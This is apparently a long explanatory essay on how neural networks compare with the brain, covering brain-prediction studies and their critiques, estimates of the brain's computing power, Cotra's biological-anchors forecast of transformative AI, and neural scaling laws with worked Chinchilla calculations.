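An early success came from research on vision. In *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014) recorded responses at 168 sites in the inferior temporal cortex, the top level of the system that monkeys and people use to recognise objects. The sites were responding to 5,760 images of animals, chairs, faces and other objects in many positions against unrelated backgrounds. The researchers then ran thousands of small artificial networks on the same images.

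Networks that were better at recognising objects were also better at predicting the activity of neurons. The correlation between the two abilities was 0.55 across about 2,000 networks with random designs, and 0.78 across another 2,000 that a computer search had tuned for recognition. The search never used the brain recordings, yet its best networks predicted the neurons as well as networks tuned for that purpose. A larger network then explained 48.5% of the variation at a typical recording site, leaving aside noise, which was nearly twice as much as the best earlier models. Predictions based on the correct category of each object were significantly worse, so the network was matching more than the categories.

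Yamins and colleagues searched for networks that recognise objects well and arrived at something like the solution that evolved in the brain. If the good solutions to a problem are few and easy to reach, training may find them in other fields too. But the team tested only layered networks whose design already borrowed from the visual system, so the similarity is less surprising than it first appears.

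### Language models and recordings from people

Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021), in *The neural architecture of language*, made the same comparison for language, using 43 language models and three sets of recordings from human brains. People read short passages for one set and listened to stories for another, both in an fMRI scanner, which tracks blood oxygen in thousands of small blocks of the brain. For the third, people read sentences while electrodes recorded directly from their brains. The best model, GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI released in 2019, scored close to 100% on the passages and the sentences, and 32% on the stories.

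Models that were better at predicting the next word had higher brain scores (r = 0.44), and no other language task showed this pattern. Schrimpf and colleagues concluded that prediction shapes how the brain understands language. Even untrained models with random parameters scored well above chance.

A score of 100% on the passages means explaining only about a tenth of the variation in the recordings. The score is relative to a ceiling, which for the passages was a correlation of 0.32, and 0.32² is about 0.10.

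The test was also flawed because Schrimpf and colleagues had divided the sentences at random between fitting and testing, which often put neighbouring sentences from one passage on both sides. The fMRI signal changes slowly, so scans taken close together look alike whatever the person is reading. In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) built a predictor that used no language, only information about which scans were close together in time, and it predicted the brain responses to the passages better than GPT-2 XL did.

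When they then kept each passage whole, sentence length and position in the passage accounted for practically all of the untrained model's score. Once they added a fixed list of numbers for each word, the same in every context, these simple features accounted for 81% of the trained model's score in one passage experiment and 90% in the other. On the stories, GPT-2 XL did no better than chance. *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026), the same group's later paper in *Nature Communications*, adds that many studies in the field avoid these mistakes.

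Feghhi and colleagues thought complex features might matter more in recordings with many hours of data per person, which they had not tested. Antonello, Vaidya and Huth (2023) used such recordings in *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI*. Three people each listened to about 20 hours of podcasts, and the researchers tested their predictions on separate stories, which avoids the problem of neighbouring scans. Each tenfold increase in a model's parameters improved the predictions by about 4.4%, until the improvement stopped at about 30 billion parameters.

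The plateau may come from the regression instead of the models. The regression used each unit's activity at four delays, because blood flow lags behind brain activity. Each layer of the 30-billion-parameter model has 7,168 units, which gives 28,672 weights to fit. The next larger model has 9,216 units per layer and 36,864 weights, more than the roughly 33,000 scans available to fit them. Using recordings from ten times as many stories improved the predictions by 122%, far more than using larger models did.

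### Whether better models are more like brains

Vision networks have improved without always becoming more like the brain, which is some evidence that this likeness is not the source of their power. Drew Linsley and colleagues reported in 2023 that networks had become worse at predicting activity in the inferior temporal cortex as they became more accurate at recognising images. Abdulkadir Gokce and Martin Schrimpf compared more than 600 vision models in 2024 and found that larger models continued to make more human-like choices, but their match to brain recordings levelled off.

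The results depend on the recordings and the models. *Applicability of scaling laws to vision encoding models* (Matsuyama, Sasaki and Nishimoto, 2023) found that fMRI predictions kept improving as models grew from 86 million to 4.3 billion parameters. *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (2026) tests over 600 models on eight sets of recordings from monkeys and people, and still describes current models as far from perfect replicas of the brain.

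Language models show a similar pattern. *fMRI predictors based on language models of increasing complexity* (2024) compared 28 of them and found that larger ones predicted brain activity better, especially in the left hemisphere, which handles most language processing in most people. But *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (2026) found that models with 3 billion parameters predicted brain activity as well as models with 7 to 14 billion. Leading models are far larger, and these prediction scores do not reflect their extra abilities in mathematics and programming.

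### Correlation and shared mechanism

A network can predict a brain's responses without working in the same way. Suppose a network recognises aeroplanes by the sky behind them, and a person recognises them by their shape. The sky and the shape appear together in ordinary photographs, so the network may predict the person's brain activity well. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues made this general argument in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2022). They argued that researchers should run experiments that change one feature at a time, and that networks reproduce very few of psychology's findings from such experiments.

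Researchers can check the method on cases where they know the right answer. *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* used each of 20 vision models to simulate human responses, then fitted all 20 to each set of responses. The model that had produced the responses did not always fit them best. If the method can confuse one artificial network with another, a good fit to a brain is weak evidence about how the brain works.

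Researchers now have the same dispute about reasoning. Andrea de Varda and colleagues found that people take longer on the problems for which reasoning models write more tokens. Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, reply that this doesn't show that people and models reason alike. Long multiplication, for example, takes more steps than short multiplication by almost any method, so people and models could both take longer on it while using different methods.

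Some recent work supports a real likeness between language models and the brain. Parra (2026), in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, found that the correlations between model representations and brain activity survive several statistical checks. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) found such correlations in speakers of Mandarin, English and French, but concluded that the correlations reveal less about shared mechanisms than people had thought. The likeness may come mostly from the meanings of words, which any good model of language has to capture.

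Experiments that change how closely a model resembles the brain are more informative than further correlations between the two. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) describes models trained to become less brain-like while keeping their ability to model language. They did worse on tests of linguistic skill than comparable models that had stayed brain-like, and training models to be more brain-like improved performance. This suggests that some of what artificial networks share with the brain is useful, at least for language.

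### Differences in learning, experience and data

Artificial networks learn by backpropagation, which computes the slopes that gradient descent needs. It starts from the error at the output and works back through the layers, using the same weights that carried the signal forward. Neuroscientists know of no way for the brain to do exactly this, because a connection between neurons carries signals mainly in one direction. Connections in the brain seem to change in response to the activity of the cells they join and to chemical signals such as dopamine. The difference may be smaller than it looks, since Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues showed in 2016 that artificial networks can learn even when the errors travel back through fixed random weights.

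People also keep learning all their lives, whereas most language models stop changing their parameters when training ends. After that, a model can use the text it is given, including its own notes, but doing so doesn't change the model itself. Further training can add knowledge, though it may also damage older skills.

A child learns by dropping cups, pushing siblings and seeing what happens, while a language model learns mostly from records that other people have left. *Divergences between Language Models and Human Brains* found that the brain responses GPT-2 XL predicted badly mainly involved social and emotional understanding and physical common sense. A child might learn these through having a body and living with other people. But extra training on data about these themes improved the model's predictions, so text can supply at least part of what is missing.

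The largest measured difference is in the amount of data each learns from. A child hears at most about 100 million words by early adolescence. Meta's LLaMA, one of the model families that Antonello and colleagues tested, learned from 1.4 trillion tokens, or about a trillion words, which is roughly 10,000 times as many.

A child also sees, touches and acts, and is born with a brain shaped by evolution, but neither fact fully explains the gap. Children who are blind from birth learn to speak fluently, and the human genome holds less than a gigabyte of information, far too little to record the strength of every connection in a brain. Most of what evolution provides must be general rules for growing and learning. Eghbal Hosseini and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models predict brain responses well even when trained on about as much language as a child might hear, but their study was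 one of those that divided sentences at random.

In 2015 Sutskever called learning more from less data the "huge open problem". Children learn from much less data than artificial networks do, which shows that current methods are missing something and that much better ones are possible. This gap matters more for work with few examples to learn from, such as treating a rare disease or running a particular family firm, than for work with plentiful data, where a company can train a model once and copy it as often as it likes.

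### Birds and aircraft

Before 1903, birds were good evidence that heavier-than-air flight was possible, but a poor guide to building aircraft. Successful aircraft kept the curved wing but did not flap. They eventually flew faster and carried more than any bird, though they still cannot land on a twig as birds can. The brain is the same kind of evidence. It makes the success of large artificial networks less surprising, and would do so even if every brain score were zero.

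Scores for similarity to the brain are a poor measure of how powerful a system is. GPT-2 XL came first in the comparison by Schrimpf and colleagues, yet it could barely write a page of a story without contradicting itself. Stockfish beats every human at chess by searching through millions of positions, which no brain does. A difference from the brain is evidence against AI becoming very powerful only if a job depends on an ability the machine lacks and the machine has no other way to do the job. For example, many professional jobs involve learning a new client's business over several months. A model with fixed parameters might manage this by keeping notes and rereading them, and researchers can test this by giving it the job.

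## Estimates of the brain's computing power and a forecast built on them

The human brain does professional work on about 20 watts, so the laws of physics evidently allow a small machine to do such work on little power. People call this argument the existence proof, and even severe critics of AI forecasting accept it. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the risks of AI since the 1990s, criticized every attempt to predict from biology when AGI will arrive, but he agreed that the problem must be solvable in principle because human brains solve it.

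The existence proof gives researchers something to measure, although it doesn't show how to build such a machine. If they can work out how much arithmetic a computer needs to do a brain's work, they can compare the answer with the speed of the computers they have. An answer of 10³⁰ FLOP/s would have been discouraging, because no computer now in prospect would be fast enough and better software might not close the gap.

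### Moravec and the retina

The roboticist Hans Moravec made a well-known early estimate of the brain's computing power in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He started with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because it was the part of the brain whose workings scientists understood best. He assumed that the retina's job was to detect edges and movement, and estimated that a computer would need about 10⁹ calculations a second to do the same. He estimated that the whole brain does about 10,000 times as much, or 10¹³ calculations a second.

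Moravec then extrapolated a graph of computer speeds and expected that in about 2010 supercomputers would reach 10¹³ calculations a second and strong AI would arrive. Supercomputers passed that speed several years early, but strong AI did not follow. An error in the brain estimate does not adequately explain this. Yudkowsky notes that, at the pace chips were improving in those years, needing a thousand times more computing power would have delayed the date by only about ten years. The larger problem was that nobody in 2010 had a program that could produce intelligence from 10¹³ calculations a second.

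### Carlsmith's estimate

Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, made the most thorough estimate so far, consulting more than 30 experts for Open Philanthropy. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to do any mental task a brain can, given the right software. A shorter account, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, compares this to counting the bricks in an old bridge. The count shows how many bricks are enough for a bridge, but a better design might need far fewer.

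Carlsmith used four methods and gave most weight to the one he called mechanistic, which counts the signals that neurons send one another. A neuron signals with short electrical pulses, or spikes. Each spike travels along a branching fibre to the junctions with other neurons, called synapses, and makes each receiving neuron slightly more or less likely to fire. The brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses, and Carlsmith thinks an average neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second. The calculation is then

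10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second = 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ arriving spikes per second,

10¹³ to 10¹⁵ arriving spikes per second × 1 to 100 FLOP each = 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

The simplest model needs only one FLOP per arriving spike, because the spike just adds a number to the receiving neuron's total, much as in an artificial network. A range of up to 100 FLOPs per spike allows for complications. The program must also compute when each neuron fires. Carlsmith allows between 100 and 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron for this, and with about 10¹¹ neurons the total is again 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

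The brain also learns, and it sends signals in ways other than spikes, such as through slow-acting chemicals, electric fields and cells that are not neurons. Carlsmith assumes that none of this adds much to the total. Many of the changes involved in learning are slower than spikes, so a program could calculate them less often. The other signals are slower, less precise or rarer than spikes, or less clearly connected with thinking. Most of the experts who had a view agreed that these signals do not account for the bulk of the brain's information processing, but nobody has shown this.

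The whole range could be wrong. One deep network that imitates a single neuron in detail is so large that imitating every neuron this way would take about 10²¹ FLOP/s. But neurons are noisy and many seem to do the same job, so a program may not need to imitate each one. The same kind of counting also overestimates the speed of a computer chip, whose true speed is known. Carlsmith found the reasons for a lower figure more convincing.

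The second method, Moravec's, is to estimate the computing power needed to imitate one part of the brain and scale up. Carlsmith points out that the retina does more than detect edges and movement. For example, it adapts to different light levels and can signal that something expected has failed to appear. Neural networks that predict the retina's output need perhaps 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. The brain is 10³ to 10⁶ times the retina, depending on whether one scales by neurons, synapses, weight or energy use, so the whole brain would need 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Image recognition suggests a much lower figure. A small network can classify an image with about 10⁹ FLOP, so it needs only 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to classify ten images a second, which is roughly a person's speed. The visual cortex has perhaps 1 to 10% of the brain's neurons, but it does far more than name objects,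 so nobody knows what share of its work the network reproduces.

The third method uses physics to set an upper limit on the computing power required. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat at body temperature. A brain running on 20 watts can therefore erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. If a computer needs no more than one FLOP for each bit the brain erases, then 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s is enough. That assumption is the weak point, and Carlsmith does not call the method airtight, though he thinks the true requirement is unlikely to be above the limit. The fourth method uses the rate at which information moves around the brain. Carlsmith mentions it only briefly and did not check its estimates.

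Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain, with less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed. He acknowledged that neuroscientists have no agreed answer, that they still can't reliably measure how a neuron turns inputs into outputs in a living, behaving animal, and that the experts who were willing to talk may have leaned towards low figures.

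By this estimate, the hardware has been available for some time. In 2020 a chip that cost about $10,000 could do up to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, and the Fugaku supercomputer, which cost about $1 billion, did 4 × 10¹⁷. Nvidia's H100 chip, launched in 2022, does about 10¹⁵ on low-precision numbers. A working system would also need enough memory and fast enough connections between memory and processor, which FLOP/s doesn't measure. Still, the estimate removes one possible objection to powerful AI, that it would need computers no one can build. Software, which spoiled Moravec's forecast, is still a problem.

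### A lifetime of computation

Today's AI developers get most of their software by training, and training has a cost in FLOP that researchers can compare with the brain's. Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's, made the comparison in a long draft report. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, supposed that a person takes about 10⁹ seconds, or 32 years, to grow from a baby into a fully productive adult. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the brain does

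10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ s = 10²⁴ FLOP

in that time. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in the same year, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train, a little under a third of a lifetime. Google's PaLM took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ in 2022, according to Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. OpenAI has not published a figure for GPT-4, which came out in 2023, but outside estimates are around 2 × 10²⁵, or twenty lifetimes.

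GPT-4 knew more facts than any person, but it could not do most professional jobs from start to finish. If the brain performs about 10²⁴ FLOP in a lifetime, then that much computation was not enough to match people with the methods of 2023. This is only weak evidence against the most optimistic reading of the brain comparison, because the figure is so uncertain. Carlsmith's full range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s implies 10²² to 10²⁶ FLOP in a lifetime, and at the top of that range GPT-4 had used only a fifth of a lifetime's computation.

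The brain and GPT-3 also used their computation very differently. If a person hears and reads a billion words by the age of 32, their brain has done about 10¹⁵ FLOP per word, much of it to see, move and get along with other people. GPT-3's training used about 10¹² FLOP for each of 300 billion tokens, roughly a thousandth of the brain's computation per word.

Cotra expected something like this, and never treated the lifetime figure of 10²⁴ FLOP as the computation that powerful AI would likely need. Neural networks need far more data than people do, and AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, had trained on 10,000 lifetimes of experience. Evolution may also give babies a head start. Manufactured products often take thousands of times more resources to make, by comparable measures, than their counterparts in nature. Cotra therefore raised the lifetime figure about a thousandfold,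 to 10²⁷ FLOP, and still thought the new figure was probably too low.

### Cotra's six anchors

The lifetime figure is one of six estimates in Cotra's report of how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020. She called them biological anchors because each is tied to some fact of biology. A model is transformative if running many copies of it would change the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did.

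Three of the anchors use the speed of the brain. Cotra assumed that a transformative model would need about 10¹⁶ FLOP for each "subjective second", the time in which it handles as much material as a person handles in a second. That is ten times Carlsmith's central figure, because human designs are probably less efficient than the brain. A network of that kind would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, and Cotra estimated how many training examples it would need from the way data needs had grown with size in existing models. The compute for training is then

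FLOP per subjective second × seconds per example × number of examples.

Cotra called the number of seconds per example the effective horizon length. It measures how much experience the model needs before anyone can tell whether a change to it was an improvement. A second or so may be enough for predicting the next word, but it could take years to learn whether a decision about running a company was good. If the model needed 3 × 10¹³ examples of 32 seconds each, the total would be about 10³¹ FLOP, and if each example were a year long, it would be about a million times more. Cotra called this length her biggest source of uncertainty and divided the possibilities into short, medium and long.

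The genome anchor keeps the brain's speed and the long horizon, but assumes the model has only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million. The idea is that evolution searched through compact genomes that grow into large brains, and engineers might manage something similar. Cotra doubted they could do it soon.

| Anchor | What sets the amount of compute | Middle estimate (FLOP) | Weight |
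|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The brain's computation from birth to 32, raised a thousandfold | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-like speed, examples of seconds to minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | Brain-like speed, as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-like speed, examples of minutes to days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-like speed, examples of hours to decades | 10³⁸ | 15% |
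| Evolution | All the computation in animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than any anchor suggests | – | 10% |

The lifetime estimate in the table is ten times the 10²⁷ above because Cotra ruled out every amount below 10²³ FLOP and reduced the probability of amounts between 10²³ and 10²⁷. A run of 10²³ FLOP cost only about $1 million, so if that were enough for transformative AI, some company would already have built it.

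The evolution anchor looks the strangest, and later accounts have garbled it. Animals with neurons have existed for about 600 million years, or roughly 10¹⁶ seconds. Cotra assumed that, over that time, the average ancestor was something like a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system does perhaps 10⁴ FLOP/s, and that 10²¹ such creatures were alive at any moment. Together they did 10²⁵ FLOP every second, so the total is

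10²⁵ FLOP/s × 10¹⁶ s = 10⁴¹ FLOP.

A 2026 article by the blogger Scott Alexander gives the figure as 10⁴⁵, which is ten thousand times too high. Yudkowsky's essay mentions 10⁴³, but that is his recollection of someone else's estimate from about 2006. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (2023) proposed lowering the figure to 1.79 × 10⁴⁰.

Cotra meant the evolution anchor to be a generous amount of computation that would very probably be enough. Natural selection is wasteful, and engineers have already trained systems to recognise objects and control movement with far less computation than evolution used. She still gave a 10% chance that even 10⁴¹ FLOP would not be enough.

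### From an amount to a date

To turn these amounts into dates, Cotra estimated how fast the largest affordable training run would grow. Epoch AI's guide to the report lists three sources of growth. Better algorithms would halve the compute needed for a given result every two to three years. The price of compute would halve about every two and a half years. Spending on a single training run would rise quickly until 2025 and then double every two years, up to a limit of 1% of the largest country's GDP. This gave a 10% chance that a transformative model would be affordable by 2031, a 50% chance by 2052 and a 78% chance by 2100. Cotra rounded the median date to 2050.

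*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* (2022) pointed out that Cotra spent most of her time on the amounts of compute, which range over more than 20 orders of magnitude, and much less on the rates of growth. In the blogger nostalgebraist's view, the model was elaborate but its result depended on one or two inputs, mainly the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper. He complained that Cotra had "spent time on the wrong things" and had based her forecast of progress in algorithms on a single paper about image recognition.

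A rough calculation shows how much the growth rate matters. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, and the medium-horizon anchor is 3 × 10³⁴, a gap of a factor of 10¹¹. Effective compute is the amount of compute multiplied by the efficiency gain from better algorithms. If it grows 3.6-fold a year, closing the gap takes about 20 years. If it grows 10.7-fold a year, closing the gap takes about 11. An anchor that is wrong by a factor of 1,000 moves the date by only about five years at the slower rate and three at the faster one.

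### What happened to the forecast

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026) reports that Cotra's assumptions implied that effective compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year. Epoch AI's measurements put the actual rate at about 10.7-fold, as the compute used in the largest training runs grew 3.6-fold a year and better algorithms made each FLOP about three times as productive every year.

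Most of the error came from underestimating algorithmic progress. Cotra expected it to add about 30% a year, but it added about 200%. The forecast of total growth was about three times too low. Algorithms account for a factor of 2.3 of that, and the remaining factor of 1.3 came from underestimating the growth in compute itself, partly because Cotra didn't account for companies running each training job for longer.

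Cotra's main evidence on algorithms was a 2020 study of the compute needed to match AlexNet, the image-recognition network that Sutskever helped build in 2012. Over seven years that amount had fallen 44-fold, halving about every 16 months. Cotra assumed that progress toward a harder goal would be slower, so she lengthened the halving time to two or three years. According to Alexander, progress was actually faster at the frontier, because researchers had already found most of the easy savings on an old task like AlexNet's, while newer work still had plenty of room to improve. Even without Cotra's adjustment, halving every 16 months is a gain of only about 1.7-fold a year, far short of threefold.

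Cotra had warned that she had done very little research on this input. Marius Hobbhahn, who later led the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, guessed in 2022 that progress would be faster. He also criticised the model for treating such rates as single numbers instead of ranges, which made its dates look more certain than they were.

Alexander's claim that a corrected model gives about 2030 is based on a different model from Cotra's. In 2023 Tom Davidson published a successor to Cotra's forecast for Open Philanthropy, which added the effect of AI speeding up AI research and moved the middle date to 2043. Davidson's best guess was that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do a fifth of them, weighted by their economic value. At 3.6-fold growth a year, that increase takes about seven years, and at 10.7-fold about four. In 2025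 John Crox put Epoch AI's measurements into Davidson's model and got 2030. That date results partly from faster growth and partly from a new, lower guess about how much compute is enough, which Crox made on the grounds that AI could already do perhaps 1 to 10% of the tasks in AI research.

Events so far have shown that one of Cotra's inputs was badly off, but not that her middle date was wrong. Alexander says that a forecast centred on the 2050s no longer seems plausible, and Cotra had moved to 2040 by 2022. But the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey gave 2050 for AGI, under a very strict definition.

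### Whether the anchors are relevant at all

In 2021 Yudkowsky objected to the whole method rather than to any single input. He argued that the compute used by a brain, or by evolution, has no useful connection with the compute that engineers will need to build AGI. The brain also uses 20 watts, he pointed out, but nobody thinks that AGI should arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. People reject that comparison because they know that brains and chips use energy in completely different ways. Yudkowsky argued that they also use computation in completely different ways, and that comparing their compute seems reasonable only because we know less about how they use it.

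He adds that the date of AGI depends on how much hardware is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much hardware they need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph the available hardware, but they have no good measure of the knowledge and almost no information about how much hardware each level of it requires. Biology doesn't provide either one. Averaging several anchors doesn't help if none of them is related to the answer.

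The comparison with watts is too strong in one respect, because training a network with more compute usually makes it more capable, in a regular way that researchers have measured, while giving it more electricity does not. So compute is at least the right kind of quantity to ask about. Yudkowsky has a stronger case when he doubts that we can learn from the brain how much compute is enough. Cotra's framework implied that the models of 2020 should be much less capable than a mouse and somewhat more capable than a bee. GPT-3 could write a passable essay, which no mouse can do, but it could not find its way to a flower and back, as a bee can, so it's hard to say what result would have shown the framework to be wrong.

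Yudkowsky also predicted that Cotra's forecast would be too late. He argued that the compute needed to build a powerful AI should keep falling as knowledge accumulates, so a forecast based on the methods of one year will tend to be too late. Cotra had allowed for this by assuming that better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two or three years. Yudkowsky replied that, at that rate, the techniques of 2006 could have matched any AI system of 2021 with about 50 times more compute, which he found absurd. Algorithms did turn out to improve much faster than Cotra had assumed.

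Alexander partly defends the forecast. He thinks Cotra was right about the hard things: progress since 2020 has come largely from more compute, effective compute can capture the improvement in algorithms, and no new paradigm has made the measurements useless. In his view, the strange anchors did little harm, because the highest and lowest roughly cancel out. Keeping only the most plausible anchor, a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days, hardly changes the result. He thinks that with better figures for compute growth and algorithmic progress, Cotra's model would have given a date in line with current expectations, and that correcting the figure for algorithmic progress alone would have brought it close.

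Critics reply that a forecast should be judged by its answer, and that having only one wrong input doesn't excuse it when that input determines the answer. They also argue that something fundamental did change. From 2024, companies got large gains by letting models use more compute on each answer and by training them with reinforcement learning to use it well. Cotra's forecasting model counted only training compute, so it couldn't account for the gains from using more compute on each answer. Alexander sees these developments as a modest change in a smooth trend, while the critics see them as the kind of new method Yudkowsky expected.

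The argument that the high and low anchors cancel out is also a weak defence. If removing them doesn't change the result, they added little information, and the forecast depends on the middle anchor. That anchor assumes that a transformative model needs about ten times the brain's speed and learns from examples some hours long. Nobody will be able to check either assumption, or the compute figure that Crox used to get 2030, until such a model exists.

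In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Holden Karnofsky, whose definition of transformative AI resembles Cotra's, suggested a more modest use for the anchors. He agreed that developers would almost certainly not build transformative AI by the brute-force training Cotra described, and that the model ignored important obstacles, such as finding suitable training data for hard tasks. But he expected that by 2060 companies would be able to afford almost any training run anyone thought necessary, and would have had 40 years to solve the other problems. He gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and two in three by 2100, and said he would find it hard to sympathise with anyone who went above 50% for 2036.

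This argument holds even if the brain comparison is wrong by a factor of a thousand, because it relies only on a generous upper limit on the compute required. But when compute would reach that limit also depends on the growth rate. Starting from GPT-3, effective compute would reach even the evolution anchor in about 2051 if it grew 3.6-fold a year, and in about 2037 if it grew 10.7-fold, provided that chips, power and budgets could keep up for that long.

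## How prediction error falls as compute grows

Cotra's anchors were guesses about how much compute a powerful model would need. Researchers can more easily find out what extra compute does for the kinds of models people already build, because they can train a series of them at different sizes and measure the loss of each.

### The first measurements

Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, made such measurements at the Chinese company Baidu for four tasks: translating German into English, predicting text, naming the object in a photograph, and transcribing speech. For each task, they trained networks on portions of the data, roughly doubling the amount each time, and searched for the best network size for each portion. The experiments used about 50 years of processor time.

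In all four tasks, the error on new examples fell along a power law,

error = k × m^(−b),

where m is the amount of training data and k and b are constants for the task. Under a power law, ten times more data always multiplies the error by the same factor, 10^(−b), however much data there was to begin with. If both axes of a graph are logarithmic, the result is a straight line, and b is its steepness.

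Theorists had mostly expected the exponent b to be 0.5 or 1. Hestness and colleagues measured about 0.3 for speech and photographs, 0.13 for translation and only 0.066 for predicting words. Ten times more data would cut the error by 68% if the exponent were 0.5, but cuts it by only 14% when the exponent is 0.066. Better network designs lowered the whole line but did not make it steeper, and two quite different designs for predicting words had almost exactly the same exponent. The steepness seems to depend more on the task and its data than on the network.

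Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, did the same for transformers at OpenAI. Their models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and their data from 22 million tokens to 23 billion, taken from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. If N is the number of parameters, D the number of tokens and C the compute, they found that

- loss falls as N^(−0.076) when only the size of the model holds it back,
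- loss falls as D^(−0.095) when only the amount of data does,
- loss falls as C^(−0.050) when only compute does, and the developer divides it well between size and training time.

The trend for compute held over a hundred-million-fold range. The shape of the network hardly affected the loss. A model with six very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers.

With an exponent of 0.05, ten times more compute cuts the loss by only about 11%, since 10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89. Halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2²⁰, or about a million, times more compute. A model with a loss of 3 gives the correct next token a typical probability of 5%. Ten times more compute would raise that to 7%, and a million times more would raise it to 22%.

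### Why the early advice on model size was wrong

A developer with a fixed amount of compute can train a large model on a little text or a smaller one on more. Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any extra compute to make the model larger. With ten times more compute, they advised making the model 5.5 times larger and training it on 1.8 times more text. Companies largely followed this advice. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion, both trained on about 300 billion tokens.

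*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the advice seems inconsistent with the exponents, since loss falls faster with more data than with more parameters. Kaplan and colleagues had derived the advice from a separate fit of loss against the number of training steps, in which longer training soon stopped helping.

Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at DeepMind and looked for the best balance in three ways:

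1. They trained models of fixed sizes for different lengths of time, and noted which size had the lowest loss at each level of compute.
2. They fixed nine amounts of compute and varied the size of the model within each. Plotted against size, the loss formed a valley, and its lowest point gave the best size.
3. They fitted a single formula for loss to all the results.

All three methods imply that model size and training data should grow at about the same rate. If compute grows by some factor, the best model size grows by that factor to the power 0.50, 0.49 or 0.46, depending on the method. Kaplan and colleagues had estimated this power at 0.73.

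Hoffmann and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the step size in gradient descent. Developers normally shrink the steps during training, and a model improves a good deal as they become small. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every model, regardless of how much data they wanted to test. Partway through a long run the steps are still large, so the loss is higher than it would be if the schedule had been planned to end there. This made short training runs look worse than they were. The error faded as compute increased, so the best model size appeared to grow faster with compute than it does.

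Kaplan and colleagues had also used mostly small models, and they didn't count the parameters that convert tokens into lists of numbers. These are a large share of a small model's parameters, but the share becomes tiny as models grow. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) reproduced the disagreement between the two laws by changing whether they counted these parameters.

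To test their advice, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla with about as much compute as Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters, a quarter as many as Gopher, and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter. It beat Gopher on almost every test. Kaplan's curves had correctly predicted that more compute would lower the loss, but companies that used them to decide how large to make their models spent a lot of money on models that were too large.

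### Working through the Chinchilla formula

The formula from the third method is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is a floor, the loss that would remain even for a perfect predictor, because nobody can know exactly which word a writer will choose next. The second term is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the extra loss from having too little data. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For Gopher and Chinchilla, they give

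Gopher: L = 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251 = 1.993,

Chinchilla: L = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.936.

Gopher's main problem was a shortage of data, which added 0.251 to its prediction error, while its limited size added only 0.052. Chinchilla's smaller size increased the error by 0.031 compared with Gopher, but its larger training dataset reduced it by 0.088.

Now suppose a developer builds a model with ten times Chinchilla's parameters and trains it on ten times the data. A network does about six operations per parameter for each training token: two to make the prediction, and four to work out how to change the parameters. Compute is therefore about 6ND, and the new model takes 100 times as much. The formula gives

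L = 1.69 + 0.038 + 0.086 = 1.814.

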